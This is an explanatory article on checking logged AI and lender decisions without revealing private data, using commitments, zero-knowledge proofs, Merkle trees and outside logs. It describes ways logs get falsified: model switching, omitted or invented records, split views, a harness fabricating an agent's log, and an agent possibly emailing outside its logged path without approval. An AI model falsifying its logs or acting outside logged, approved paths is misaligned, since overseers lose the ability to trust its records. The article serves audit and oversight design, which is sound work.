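# Checking logged AI decisions without seeing private data: Merkle proofs, zero-knowledge proofs and random spot-checks

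## What the auditor wants to know, and the tools for keeping data hidden

Banks, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, and many of these systems log each decision. An outside auditor checks that the logged decisions are genuine, that they came from the model the organisation says it uses, and that they meet a stated standard. Giving the auditor the whole log and the model would be simplest, but the organisation often can't or won't do so because the log is full of private data and the model is valuable. Methods from cryptography and statistics let the auditor do much of the checking without seeing either.

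Suppose a lender's model made 1,048,576 (2^20) loan decisions in one quarter. The log holds one record per decision, containing what the applicant submitted, the model's answer, the model's version and the time. The lender says that one approved version of the model made every decision and that the decisions meet its lending standard. The auditor wants to check both claims but isn't allowed to read the applicants' files or the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its answers.

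### Who distrusts whom

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out that lenders review detailed financial information about each applicant, and that disclosing it may be undesirable or even illegal. They add that publishing the decision rule can give away trade secrets. In *OATH*, which describes a system for proving that a model treats groups equally, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) argue that nobody will use an audit method in practice unless it protects both the model and the data.

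That claim is too strong as a description of banking. According to Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, US banks send examiners validation reports and, "not infrequently", the model weights and validation data too. They object that every hand-off adds another party who could leak customer files or a commercially sensitive model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the guidance that Uddin and colleagues worked from, adds that a bank that buys a model from a vendor may never receive the code, data or method behind it. Such a bank couldn't show the model to an auditor, but the lender in the example holds its own model.

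A company's claim of secrecy does not always prevent a public authority from seeing its data. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a firm that invokes trade secrets or the protection of other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A regulator with legal powers may therefore be able to see everything. Hidden-data audits matter most when the auditor has no such powers, or when both sides want fewer people to hold the files.

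The auditor distrusts the lender because the lender gains from a clean result. Suppose 1% of its records, about 10,500, break the standard. If the lender chooses which 300 records to show, it can pick them all from the more than one million clean ones. It could also edit the bad records first, or run a more compliant model during the audit. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which engine software worked differently in tests than on the road. Franzese and colleagues call the AI equivalent "model switching".

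The lender is called the provider, or prover, and the auditor is called the verifier. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) makes two common assumptions: the provider may submit any model and any data to pass the audit, and the auditor will follow the agreed procedure but try to learn whatever it can. The applicants have reasons to distrust both, because they want a correct answer from the lender and never agreed to let an auditor read their bank statements.

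### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives one that looks unrelated. The Insights Association's *FTC Warns That Hashing Data is Not Anonymization* quotes an example from US Federal Trade Commission staff, in which the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. SHA-256, a widely used function, gives a hash twice that long, 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the lender gives the auditor the hash of a record in April, it can't produce a different record with that hash in June.

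The hash hides the record only if the record is hard to guess. In a 2012 post for the FTC, Ed Felten pointed out that there are only a billion possible US Social Security numbers, so a laptop can hash all of them within minutes and see which one matches. FTC staff repeated the warning in 2024, for email addresses and phone numbers as well. A loan record can be far easier to guess than a Social Security number. If an auditor already knows everything in it except the answer, there are only two possibilities to try, "approved" and "denied".

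The remedy is a salt, a random number that the lender attaches to the data before hashing. New York City hashed its taxi licence numbers without one, and there were so few possible numbers that anyone could hash them all and look up the matches. Cook's *Taxis and hash functions* explains that attaching a random number to each licence number would have blocked this lookup.

A salted hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. Let r be the record "application 48,213: denied" and let s be a random salt of 256 bits. The lender computes c = H(s, r), where H is the hash function, gives c to the auditor, and keeps s and r to itself. To open the commitment later, the lender reveals s and r, and the auditor hashes them and checks that the result is c. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope, with the salt in the role of what they call an opening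 key. A commitment needs two properties:

- **Binding.** The lender can't open c to a different record. Changing "denied" to "approved" would require a second pair of salt and record with the same hash. Even a lender that prepared both versions in advance would need around 2^128 attempts to find such a pair, which is out of reach.
- **Hiding.** The auditor can't work out r from c. Guessing "denied" no longer helps, because testing the guess means trying some 10^77 possible salts.

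Each record needs its own salt. If the lender used one salt for the whole log, opening a single record would expose all the others to guessing.

None of this makes the record true, because the lender can seal an invented record as easily as a real one. It can also seal nonsense that it cannot open. In that case, as Kroll and colleagues note, an observer can tell that the lender misbehaved but not what it did, and an authority might reasonably punish it and assume the worst about the missing file.

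A commitment also doesn't show who made it, so the lender adds a digital signature. It uses a private key to compute a signature on c and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits c. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check. Once the lender has signed c and sent it over, it can't credibly claim in June that the auditor made the value up, and the auditor can't pass off another value as the lender's. The signature doesn't prove the date, since the lender could sign something in June and write "1 April" on it. Kroll and colleagues therefore want commitments published somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the US government's official journal.

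### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment shows the auditor everything inside it. A zero-knowledge proof instead convinces the auditor that a statement about the hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. In the usual form, described by Luck and colleagues, both sides see a public statement, and only the prover holds a private witness. A fixed relation between the two determines whether the witness makes the statement true.

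Suppose c is now a commitment to one applicant's income. The public statement is "c opens to an income of at least $40,000". The private witness is the income itself, $52,300, together with the salt. The relation requires that the salt and the income hash to c and that the income is at least $40,000. From a valid proof, the auditor learns that both checks succeed, but not that the income is $52,300.

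Such a proof must have three properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a very small probability called the soundness error. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), which introduced zero-knowledge proofs, illustrates both soundness and zero knowledge with an example from number theory. If the claim being proved is true, the prover can tell two sorts of disguised number apart. The verifier secretly tosses a coin n times, sends a number of one sort or the other according to each toss, and asks the prover to sort them. If the claim is false, the two sorts look exactly alike, so the prover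 can only guess, and the probability that every guess is right is 2^-n, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 tosses. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, not the prover.

An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, since it already knew how its coins fell. But a cheating verifier could send 42 in place of the first disguised number. The answer would then reveal which sort 42 belongs to, which the verifier may have had no practical way of finding out. So the example may not be zero-knowledge, and Goldwasser and colleagues construct a more careful proof of the same claim. Their definition rules out such leaks by requiring that any verifier, even a cheating one, could have generated everything it sees during the proof by itself in a reasonable time, knowing only that the statement is true.

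The auditor needs proof that the lender holds an income above $40,000 and a salt that together hash to c. A proof that such a pair exists would be worthless, because there are so many possible salts that one almost certainly does, whatever income the lender sealed. Luck and colleagues call the stronger requirement, that the lender hold the pair, knowledge soundness. Because the commitment is binding, the lender can't feasibly hold two openings of it, so the pair it holds should be the one it sealed.

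A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the statement it proves and whatever follows from that statement. If the lender proves that an income is at least $52,000 and then that it is below $53,000, the auditor knows the income to within $1,000, even though both proofs are perfectly zero-knowledge.

### From cryptography to oversight

These tools are older than the AI systems that auditors might now use them on. Merkle's 1979 thesis has chapters on one-way hash functions and on a "certified digital signature". Hash trees, now called Merkle trees, come from that work and combine the hashes of many records into one. The paper that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff submitted in 1985 gave zero-knowledge proofs for just two problems, both in number theory. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson then showed that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, a zero-knowledge proof exists for every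 statement in the class NP, which contains the statements a computer can check quickly once it has the witness. That result makes an audit conceivable, because it covers statements such as "The committed model, given this committed application, answers 'denied'". Anyone who had the weights and the file could check that statement by rerunning the model.

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, proposed using these tools to oversee automated decisions. In their scheme, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to its decision rule, the inputs of a case and the outcome, then proves in zero knowledge that the rule applied to those inputs gives that outcome. If the rule involves chance, the random numbers must come from a source the decision-maker can't rig.

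They work out the scheme for the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect manipulation, and programming errors initially produced wrong results in the lottery for fiscal year 2012. The government can't simply publish the list of entrants, because they want their applications kept private. Commitments and proofs would let outsiders check the draw without seeing the list. They acknowledge that it is harder to prove that the entrants in the draw are the people who applied, with no invented names among them, and the lender's log has the same weakness.

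The scheme establishes "procedural regularity", the consistent use of rules announced beforehand, but it doesn't make those rules good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, objects that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. The two sides are closer on this point than the exchange suggests. Kroll and colleagues also leave it to policymakers to decide what counts as discrimination, and they want fairness reviews to continue after decisions have taken effect.

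### What a proof settles and what a sample estimates

Cryptography can show that a record is unchanged, or that the lender followed a particular computation, but it doesn't by itself show how often the lender's decisions are wrong. A commitment to the log fixes the 10,500 bad records just as firmly as the other 1,038,000, and a proof that the approved model produced a decision is valid even if the decision is bad. To find out how common bad decisions are, somebody has to test records against the standard. Testing a random sample gives an estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample size.

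Sampling has the opposite weakness. If the lender rewrote its bad records before the audit, the auditor would find no problems even in a random sample.

A prover and verifier can make the soundness error as small as they like, for instance by tossing more coins, but better cryptography does not reduce a sample's margin of error. Uddin and colleagues, for example, used real US mortgage applications from 2022 to measure how far a model's approval rates differed between two groups. They produced 32 zero-knowledge proofs covering a sample of 32,768 applications, and every proof passed. The gap they obtained still differed by up to 0.0029 from the gap in the full set of test data. Another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different gap. Because the difference came from sampling and not from a fault in the proofs, more valid proofs about the same applications would not have reduced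 it.

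## Stating the claim and the records that would settle it

The auditor has to know what the lender is claiming before it can choose between a proof and a sample. "Our model treats applicants correctly" could mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

### Four meanings of "correct"

Suppose the person who filed application 48,213 earns $52,300 a year, but a clerk types $25,300. The model receives the wrong figure and outputs "denied", and the lender logs the figure and the output.

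The record is correct in the sense that nobody has altered it. To confirm this, the auditor needs a commitment that the lender made soon after the decision and an opening that matches it. The typing error doesn't affect this check.

The answer may also be correct in the sense that the committed model, whose weights the lender fixed by a commitment before the audit, answers "denied" when given $25,300 and the rest of the file. To check this, someone has to rerun the model on the same input, or the lender has to prove in zero knowledge that a run gives the logged answer. Comparing hashes can't establish it. An unaltered record can fail this check. If the lender quietly switched to a cheaper model in May and logged its answers faithfully, the log would accurately record decisions made by the wrong model.

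"Correct" can also describe the log as a whole, for example if fewer than 1% of the decisions break the lender's own rules. No single record can settle that, so the auditor needs a rule that sorts every record into pass or fail, and must then count the failures in the whole log or a random sample. The auditor also needs some assurance that the log is complete, since a lender can lower its measured failure rate by leaving failures out.

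Finally, the decision itself may have been wrong. This one probably was, because the applicant earns twice the logged income. Every check so far could still come out in the lender's favour, because a commitment can be made to a false income. To find the error, somebody has to look at a payslip or ask the applicant.

Accurate figures wouldn't settle the matter either. Whether a denial was right depends partly on whether the applicant would have repaid, and an applicant who was denied has no repayments to examine. A single default on an approved loan is weak evidence of a mistake, because if the model correctly puts a group's risk of default at 4%, about one borrower in 25 will default. The auditor would need repayment results from many loans, or experienced loan officers to reassess a set of files. The lender could then commit to those results and prove a statistic about them, but the auditor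 would still be relying on whoever recorded the repayments or judged the files.

### Four things to fix beforehand

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what a claim needs before anyone can check it. The work concerns AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email, but the method carries over to loan decisions. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things in advance:

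- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test without anyone checking the records. Zhao adapts the idea from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which practitioners ask, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. Agreeing on these points early also protects both sides, because otherwise a lender with a bad result could say that an older version of its rules applied in April, and an auditor could tighten the rules after seeing the data. The value of a record also depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

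Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope and each action conforms. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

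### One email without an approval

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before each such email is sent. A grant is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. An authorisation server logs the grants, a mail gateway logs the deliveries and the agent logs its own actions.

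All three logs agree about one email. The user approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the matching attachment four seconds later. Another email went out on 6 March after the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorisation server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete, the email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

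A third email also lacks a grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so Zhao classes the email as undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate failing. Another email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

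The contradiction doesn't show that the user never meant to send the email of 6 March, and it doesn't show who is legally responsible for it.

### Why one exception is enough to refute

One email without a grant makes the claim "every email had a grant" false, regardless of how many other emails had one. The auditor can therefore report a contradiction while other records are still missing.

To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out any email sent without a grant, including emails it hasn't seen. Zhao proves how demanding this is by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with grants. In the other, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor that reads nothing else must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if c exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it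 doesn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log wouldn't help, since a signature covers only the entries the log contains. A gateway would help because it would log c, provided that every email must pass through it and the agent's operators don't control it.

This is a problem for the lender, because its auditor will probably examine only a few hundred of the 1,048,576 records. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling. A clean sample can't support a claim about every decision, because the unexamined records might contain a failure. The lender can either prove something about every record in the log, which takes a lot of computation, or claim only that the failure rate is below some limit. If it claims that fewer than 1% of decisions broke the rules, the claim allows up to 10,485 failures, and one bad record no longer refutes it. This claim is weaker, but a random sample can support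 it at a confidence level that both sides choose beforehand.

### The lender's claim, rewritten

"Our model treats applicants correctly" has to become at least two claims, since one concerns which model made the decisions and the other concerns the decisions themselves. The lender might write them like this:

| | Which model decided | Whether decisions met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The committed model gave every logged answer | Fewer than 1% of decisions broke the lending limits |
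| Policy and version | Model version 3.1, whose weights the lender committed to on 31 March | Lending limits, version 2: approve no loan with repayments above 40% of income; deny none with repayments below 10% if the applicant has missed no payment in five years |
| Actions and period | All loan decisions from 1 April to 30 June | The same decisions |
| Records and writers | Decision log and model commitment (lender); list of credit checks (credit bureau) | Decision log (lender); list of credit checks (credit bureau) |
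| Contradicted if | The committed model gives a different answer for any one authentic record | The evidence puts the failure rate at 1% or more, at the agreed confidence |
| Supported if | The log covers every application and every record passes | The log covers every application and the evidence puts the failure rate below 1%, at the agreed confidence |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds | Neither condition holds |

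The credit bureau has the same role here as the mail gateway. In this example the lender requests a credit report on every applicant, and the bureau keeps its own list of the requests. Bank transfers would be a poorer second record. They would reveal an approved loan that was missing from the log, but not a missing denial, because a denial moves no money. A lender accused of unfair denials has the most reason to hide denials. Zhao advises that a second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. Here that might be a reference number and a date, so the auditor could compare the bureau's list with the log without reading anyone's credit report.

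Credit checks and logged records have to be compared in both directions. Suppose 15,000 of the 1,048,576 decisions broke the limits, a failure rate of 1.43%. If the lender drops 6,000 of the failures from the log, the rate falls to 0.86% and the claim appears to hold. Credit checks without matching records would point to this omission. The lender could instead keep every failure and add 500,000 invented decisions that comply, which would lower the rate to 0.97%. In that case, records without matching credit checks would point to the invented decisions.

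Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never makes them up. This assumption does little harm when the claim is about every action, because an invented clean record can't cancel a real violation. But invented clean records can change a percentage, so the lender's auditor should drop the assumption when the claim is a percentage.

Application 48,213 shows how much the rewriting leaves out. Suppose the loan would have cost $4,000 a year to repay. That is 16% of the logged income, so the limits permit a denial. But it is less than 8% of the applicant's real income, and if the applicant had missed no payments, the limits would have forbidden a denial. The record passes because the auditor applies the rule to the logged figure. So even if the auditor supports both claims, the lender can't truthfully advertise that an audit found it treated applicants correctly.

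The lender also wrote the limits, and could have made them so loose that almost any decision would pass. Zhao's verdicts apply only to the stated policy, so the auditor has to judge whether that policy is worth testing before agreeing to the work. No one has yet shown how well the method performs in practice. Zhao's email records are constructed examples, and Zhao proposes a trial with planted violations and deleted records but has not run one.

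### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

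Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit decisions, so a lender can't tell from it whether each record must hold the full application, the answer and the model version. Its wording also doesn't require a log that the owner can't edit later.

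These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. A system already in service on its start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

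The Act is clearer about what public authorities may see. Under Article 21, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must give a competent authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a lender that built its own model fits. Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulated financial firms must keep them with their other financial-services documentation. Retention matters to an audit because a commitment is of little use once the lender has deleted the record behind it.

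For a regulated lender, the authority is normally its national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The supervisor gets full access to the system's documentation, training data and test data where its task requires them. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other tests and audits insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the supervisor.

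An independent auditor has no comparable right under these provisions. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require assessment by an outside body. The regulation also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, appoint external auditors, but only for systems the Office supervises itself, which don't normally include a bank's credit model. Unless some other law required an outside audit, the lender would have to agree to one. The lender and the auditor would also have to decide for themselves how to check that the log was complete and unaltered.

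Standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, and Zhao found that it had been at stage 50.20, the ballot on that draft, since 28 August. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standards build on the international ones and add a legal presumption that a system which follows them complies with the Act.

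The European Commission describes the standards as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", since they also help authorities know what to check. It is less clear whether they will help an auditor test a particular claim. Zhao couldn't read either logging standard, and found that the drafts from other bodies describe what a system should record but not which records would settle a given claim.

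## Fixing the log with a Merkle tree

Both of the lender's claims concern the same set of records, so the lender has to fix that set before it learns which records the auditor will pick. A Merkle tree lets the lender do this with a single 32-byte value, the Merkle root, and still lets the auditor check any record without having the others. Sending a separate commitment for each of the 1,048,576 records would take 33.5 megabytes. Hashing the whole log at once would also produce a single value, but then nobody could check one record without having all the others.

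### Eight records, one root

Suppose the log has only eight records, r0 to r7. The lender picks a fresh random salt for each one, s0 to s7, and computes a leaf hash for every record:

leaf hash = H(0, salt, record)

It then hashes neighbouring leaf hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one value is left:

inner node = H(1, left child, right child)

The 0 and 1 are prefixes, whose purpose comes up below. Eight leaf hashes give four inner nodes, then two, then the root.

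Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so take a toy version. To combine a left value x with a right value y, compute 3x + 5y, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. If the eight leaf hashes are 14, 62, 35, 81, 27, 50, 93 and 8, the tree looks like this:

```
                     90
              /              \
          17                    66
        /    \                /    \
      61      25            40      28
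     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    14  62  35  81        27  50  93   8
    r0  r1  r2  r3        r4  r5  r6  r7
```

The 61, for instance, comes from 3 × 14 + 5 × 62 = 352, which leaves a remainder of 61.

The lender publishes the root, 90. When the auditor later asks for r5, the lender sends the record and its salt, along with an inclusion proof made up of the numbers 27, 28 and 17. These are the hashes that sit beside the path from r5 up to the root. The auditor then does the following:

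1. Hash the salt and the record, which gives 50.
2. Combine 27 on the left with 50 on the right: 331, remainder 40.
3. Combine 40 on the left with 28 on the right: 260, remainder 66.
4. Combine 17 on the left with 66 on the right: 381, remainder 90, which matches the published root.

The record's position determines which side each hash goes on. If the lender tried to pass off r2 as r5, the hashes would go on the wrong sides and the result wouldn't match.

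Suppose the lender changes r5 from "denied" to "approved", which changes its leaf hash to 71. The same steps now end at 16 instead of 90. With the toy hash, the lender can hide the change by sending a false neighbour. If it sends 89 in place of 27, the second step gives 40 again and the final result is 90. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a replacement.

A tree over 2^20 records has 20 levels of hashing above the leaves, so an inclusion proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Proofs for 300 records take at most 192 kilobytes, and doubling the log adds only one hash to each proof. An older design, the hash chain, includes each entry's hash in the next entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that, for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present. The paper's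 tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

### Why each leaf needs a salt and a prefix

An inclusion proof contains hashes of other people's records. The proof for r5 includes 27, the leaf hash of r4, a stranger's loan decision. Without salts, the auditor could guess the contents of r4 and check each guess against that hash. The next hash in the proof, 28, covers two records, but an auditor who knew everything in them except the answers would have only four combinations to try. A separate salt in every leaf prevents this guessing. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft standard for publishing users' encryption keys, likewise stores commitments in its tree instead of the values.

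The prefixes prevent a different trick. Without them, the lender would hash a record and a pair of hashes the same way. It could present the joined leaf hashes of r4 and r5 as one record, and use 28 and 17 to "prove" that this record lies under the root. It could also log a pair of hashes as an entry and decide later whether to reveal one meaningless entry or the two records behind it, so the root would no longer fix a single log. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling avoid this by putting the byte 00 in front of every leaf and 01 in front of every inner node before hashing.

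The lender should sign the number of records together with the root. The auditor then knows how long each proof should be, and can later draw its sample from the right range.

### Proving that the log only grew

If the lender publishes its first root on 30 June, at the end of the quarter, it can rewrite an April decision at any time until then. It should therefore publish a new root often, perhaps every evening, each time with a consistency proof, which shows that it has only added records since the previous root.

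In the eight-record example, suppose the lender also published a root after the first three records. The leaf hash of r2 had no partner yet, so the lender combined 61 with 35 and got 67. The consistency proof between that root and the final one consists of 35, 81, 61 and 66. From these, the auditor rebuilds both roots:

- The old root: 61 with 35 gives 67.
- The new root: 35 with 81 gives 25, 61 with 25 gives 17, and 17 with 66 gives 90.

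Both calculations use the same hashes, 61 and 35, which fix r0, r1 and r2, so the lender can't have altered, removed or reordered those three records in between. For a log of 2^20 records, a consistency proof has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach designed these proofs for logs whose keeper is not trusted. Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree to log website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Its first specification is *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie and colleagues, 2013; RFC 6962), and the 2021 version is RFC 9162. Anyone can download the public logs and look for certificates issued for their site without permission.

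A consistency proof doesn't protect a record until a published root covers it. If roots are published daily, the lender can still rewrite up to a day's decisions, about 11,500. The proofs are also useless if nobody asks for them. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, whoever submits an event must immediately pass the resulting commitment to the auditors, so that the log's keeper can't quietly abandon that commitment and restart the log from an earlier point.

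### Different roots for different people

Even if every proof checks out, the lender might be keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. In the earlier case, the lender wants to hide 6,000 of its 15,000 failures. It could show its customers the root of the full log and show the auditor the root of a log without those 6,000. Any customer who asked would get a valid inclusion proof. The auditor would get valid proofs too, but would measure a failure rate below the 1% limit.

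The two sides can expose it by comparing roots. If the lender has signed two different roots for the same date, it can't produce a consistency proof between them, and its own signatures are evidence against it. The difficulty is getting people to compare roots. Laurie and colleagues mention "gossip", in which users of a log exchange the roots they have seen, but leave the method undefined. They conclude that, for now, people have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the log's keeper could instead post its commitments somewhere public, so that all auditors receive the same ones. This is easy for the lender, which needs to publish only one small value a day.

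Some recent AI logging systems leave this step out. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), has no gossip or witness protocol, so its developers classify it as a local evidence mechanism.

### What logging systems for AI agents cost

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) built a system that records each action an AI agent takes, links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It combines each tree's root with the last published value and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite.

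In one experiment, a 10,000-event log was tampered with at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because no later event could reveal the change. Adding Merkle trees caught them at all ten. Neither method detected a second version of the log that split off from the first, whatever the position of the split, because both versions were internally valid. Comparing the second version with the published roots exposed it every time.

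The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Signing the blockchain transaction added around 30 milliseconds to every hundredth event. At these rates, the lender would need about six minutes of computing time and 540 megabytes of storage for the whole quarter. Writing 10,486 roots would cost about $24 at the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for a cheap blockchain, or roughly $72,000 on the main Ethereum network. The lender could avoid nearly all of these fees by publishing a root only once a day.

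These measurements come mostly from synthetic workloads on one machine, but the overhead is so small that even a tenfold error would hardly matter to a lender. The method's limits matter more. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't aim for a complete log, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They also don't vouch for entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, and they warn that a root is no help if the operator has lost the underlying data. Their method hashes each event's contents without a salt, so an auditor who received only the hash of a loan record could guess the record's contents and check each guess against the hash.

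*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system designed for agents on personal computers, which has similar overhead. It handles about 400 actions per second, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds, and an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. But Zhang assumes that nobody with full control of the machine will attack the log. Such a person could stop the software, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The lender has that control over its own servers, so an auditor couldn't rely on PunkGo without outside copies of its roots.

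### What an inclusion proof leaves open

A valid inclusion proof shows that the record was in the log, at that position, when the lender fixed the root. It doesn't show that the record is true. Application 48,213 gets a valid proof even though its income of $25,300 was mistyped. The proof also doesn't show that the committed model produced the answer, since an employee could have typed "denied" by hand.

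An inclusion proof also doesn't show what else the log contains. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a search that should return 20 entries but returns only ten. Each of the ten has a valid inclusion proof, but the proofs don't reveal that the other ten are missing. The auditor could be misled in the same way if it asked the lender for "all denials in May". It can avoid this by asking for records by position, or by obtaining every entry and doing the search itself. Crosby and Wallach instead build searchable attributes into the tree so that the log's keeper can prove that a search result is complete, though the proof doesn't cover decisions that were never logged.

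A decision that the lender never logged is harder to find. Like the unlogged email in Zhao's two histories, it leaves the root and every proof the same as if it had never been made. Zhao proves that having an independent party hold copies of the roots doesn't help, because the copies only prevent the lender from changing what it submitted. No check on the log and its roots can therefore support a claim that the log is complete. Numbering the records doesn't help either, because the lender can number them after leaving some out. The auditor needs a record that the lender doesn't control, like the mail gateway's.

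Records can also go missing by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or blocks AI agents' actions. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and it lost seven decisions that users had already received. The hash chain still verified every time, because losing those entries only made it shorter.

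Shaw's design saves the record before releasing the decision, and releases no decision if saving fails. Across 70 runs, with 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, it never lost the record of a decision that a user had received. It limited each customer of the service to a median of 58.5 decisions per second, but the lender makes only one every seven or eight seconds. As a side effect, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the user, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone acted on the decision. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest, which an auditor can't assume.

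### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software that writes the log is dishonest. An AI agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced.

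The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. The omissions passed, as expected from Zhao's argument. The fabrications passed for a similar reason: the harness computed the chain over whatever it had written, true or false.

Dai and colleagues also kept a second log outside the harness, in which a separate process recorded every message to and from the model, every program that ran and every file that changed. They then compared the two logs. Items that appeared only in the outside log pointed to omissions, and items that appeared only in the harness's record pointed to fabrications. Together, the two checks caught all 28.

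This was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the matching rules before collecting 84 new runs that used another company's model. They altered copies of 66 records, and the checks caught 64. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for fabrications flagged none and the check for omissions flagged 15. All 15 had real omissions, though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records.

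Careful reading was a poor substitute for checking records against the outside log. Without the log, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones.

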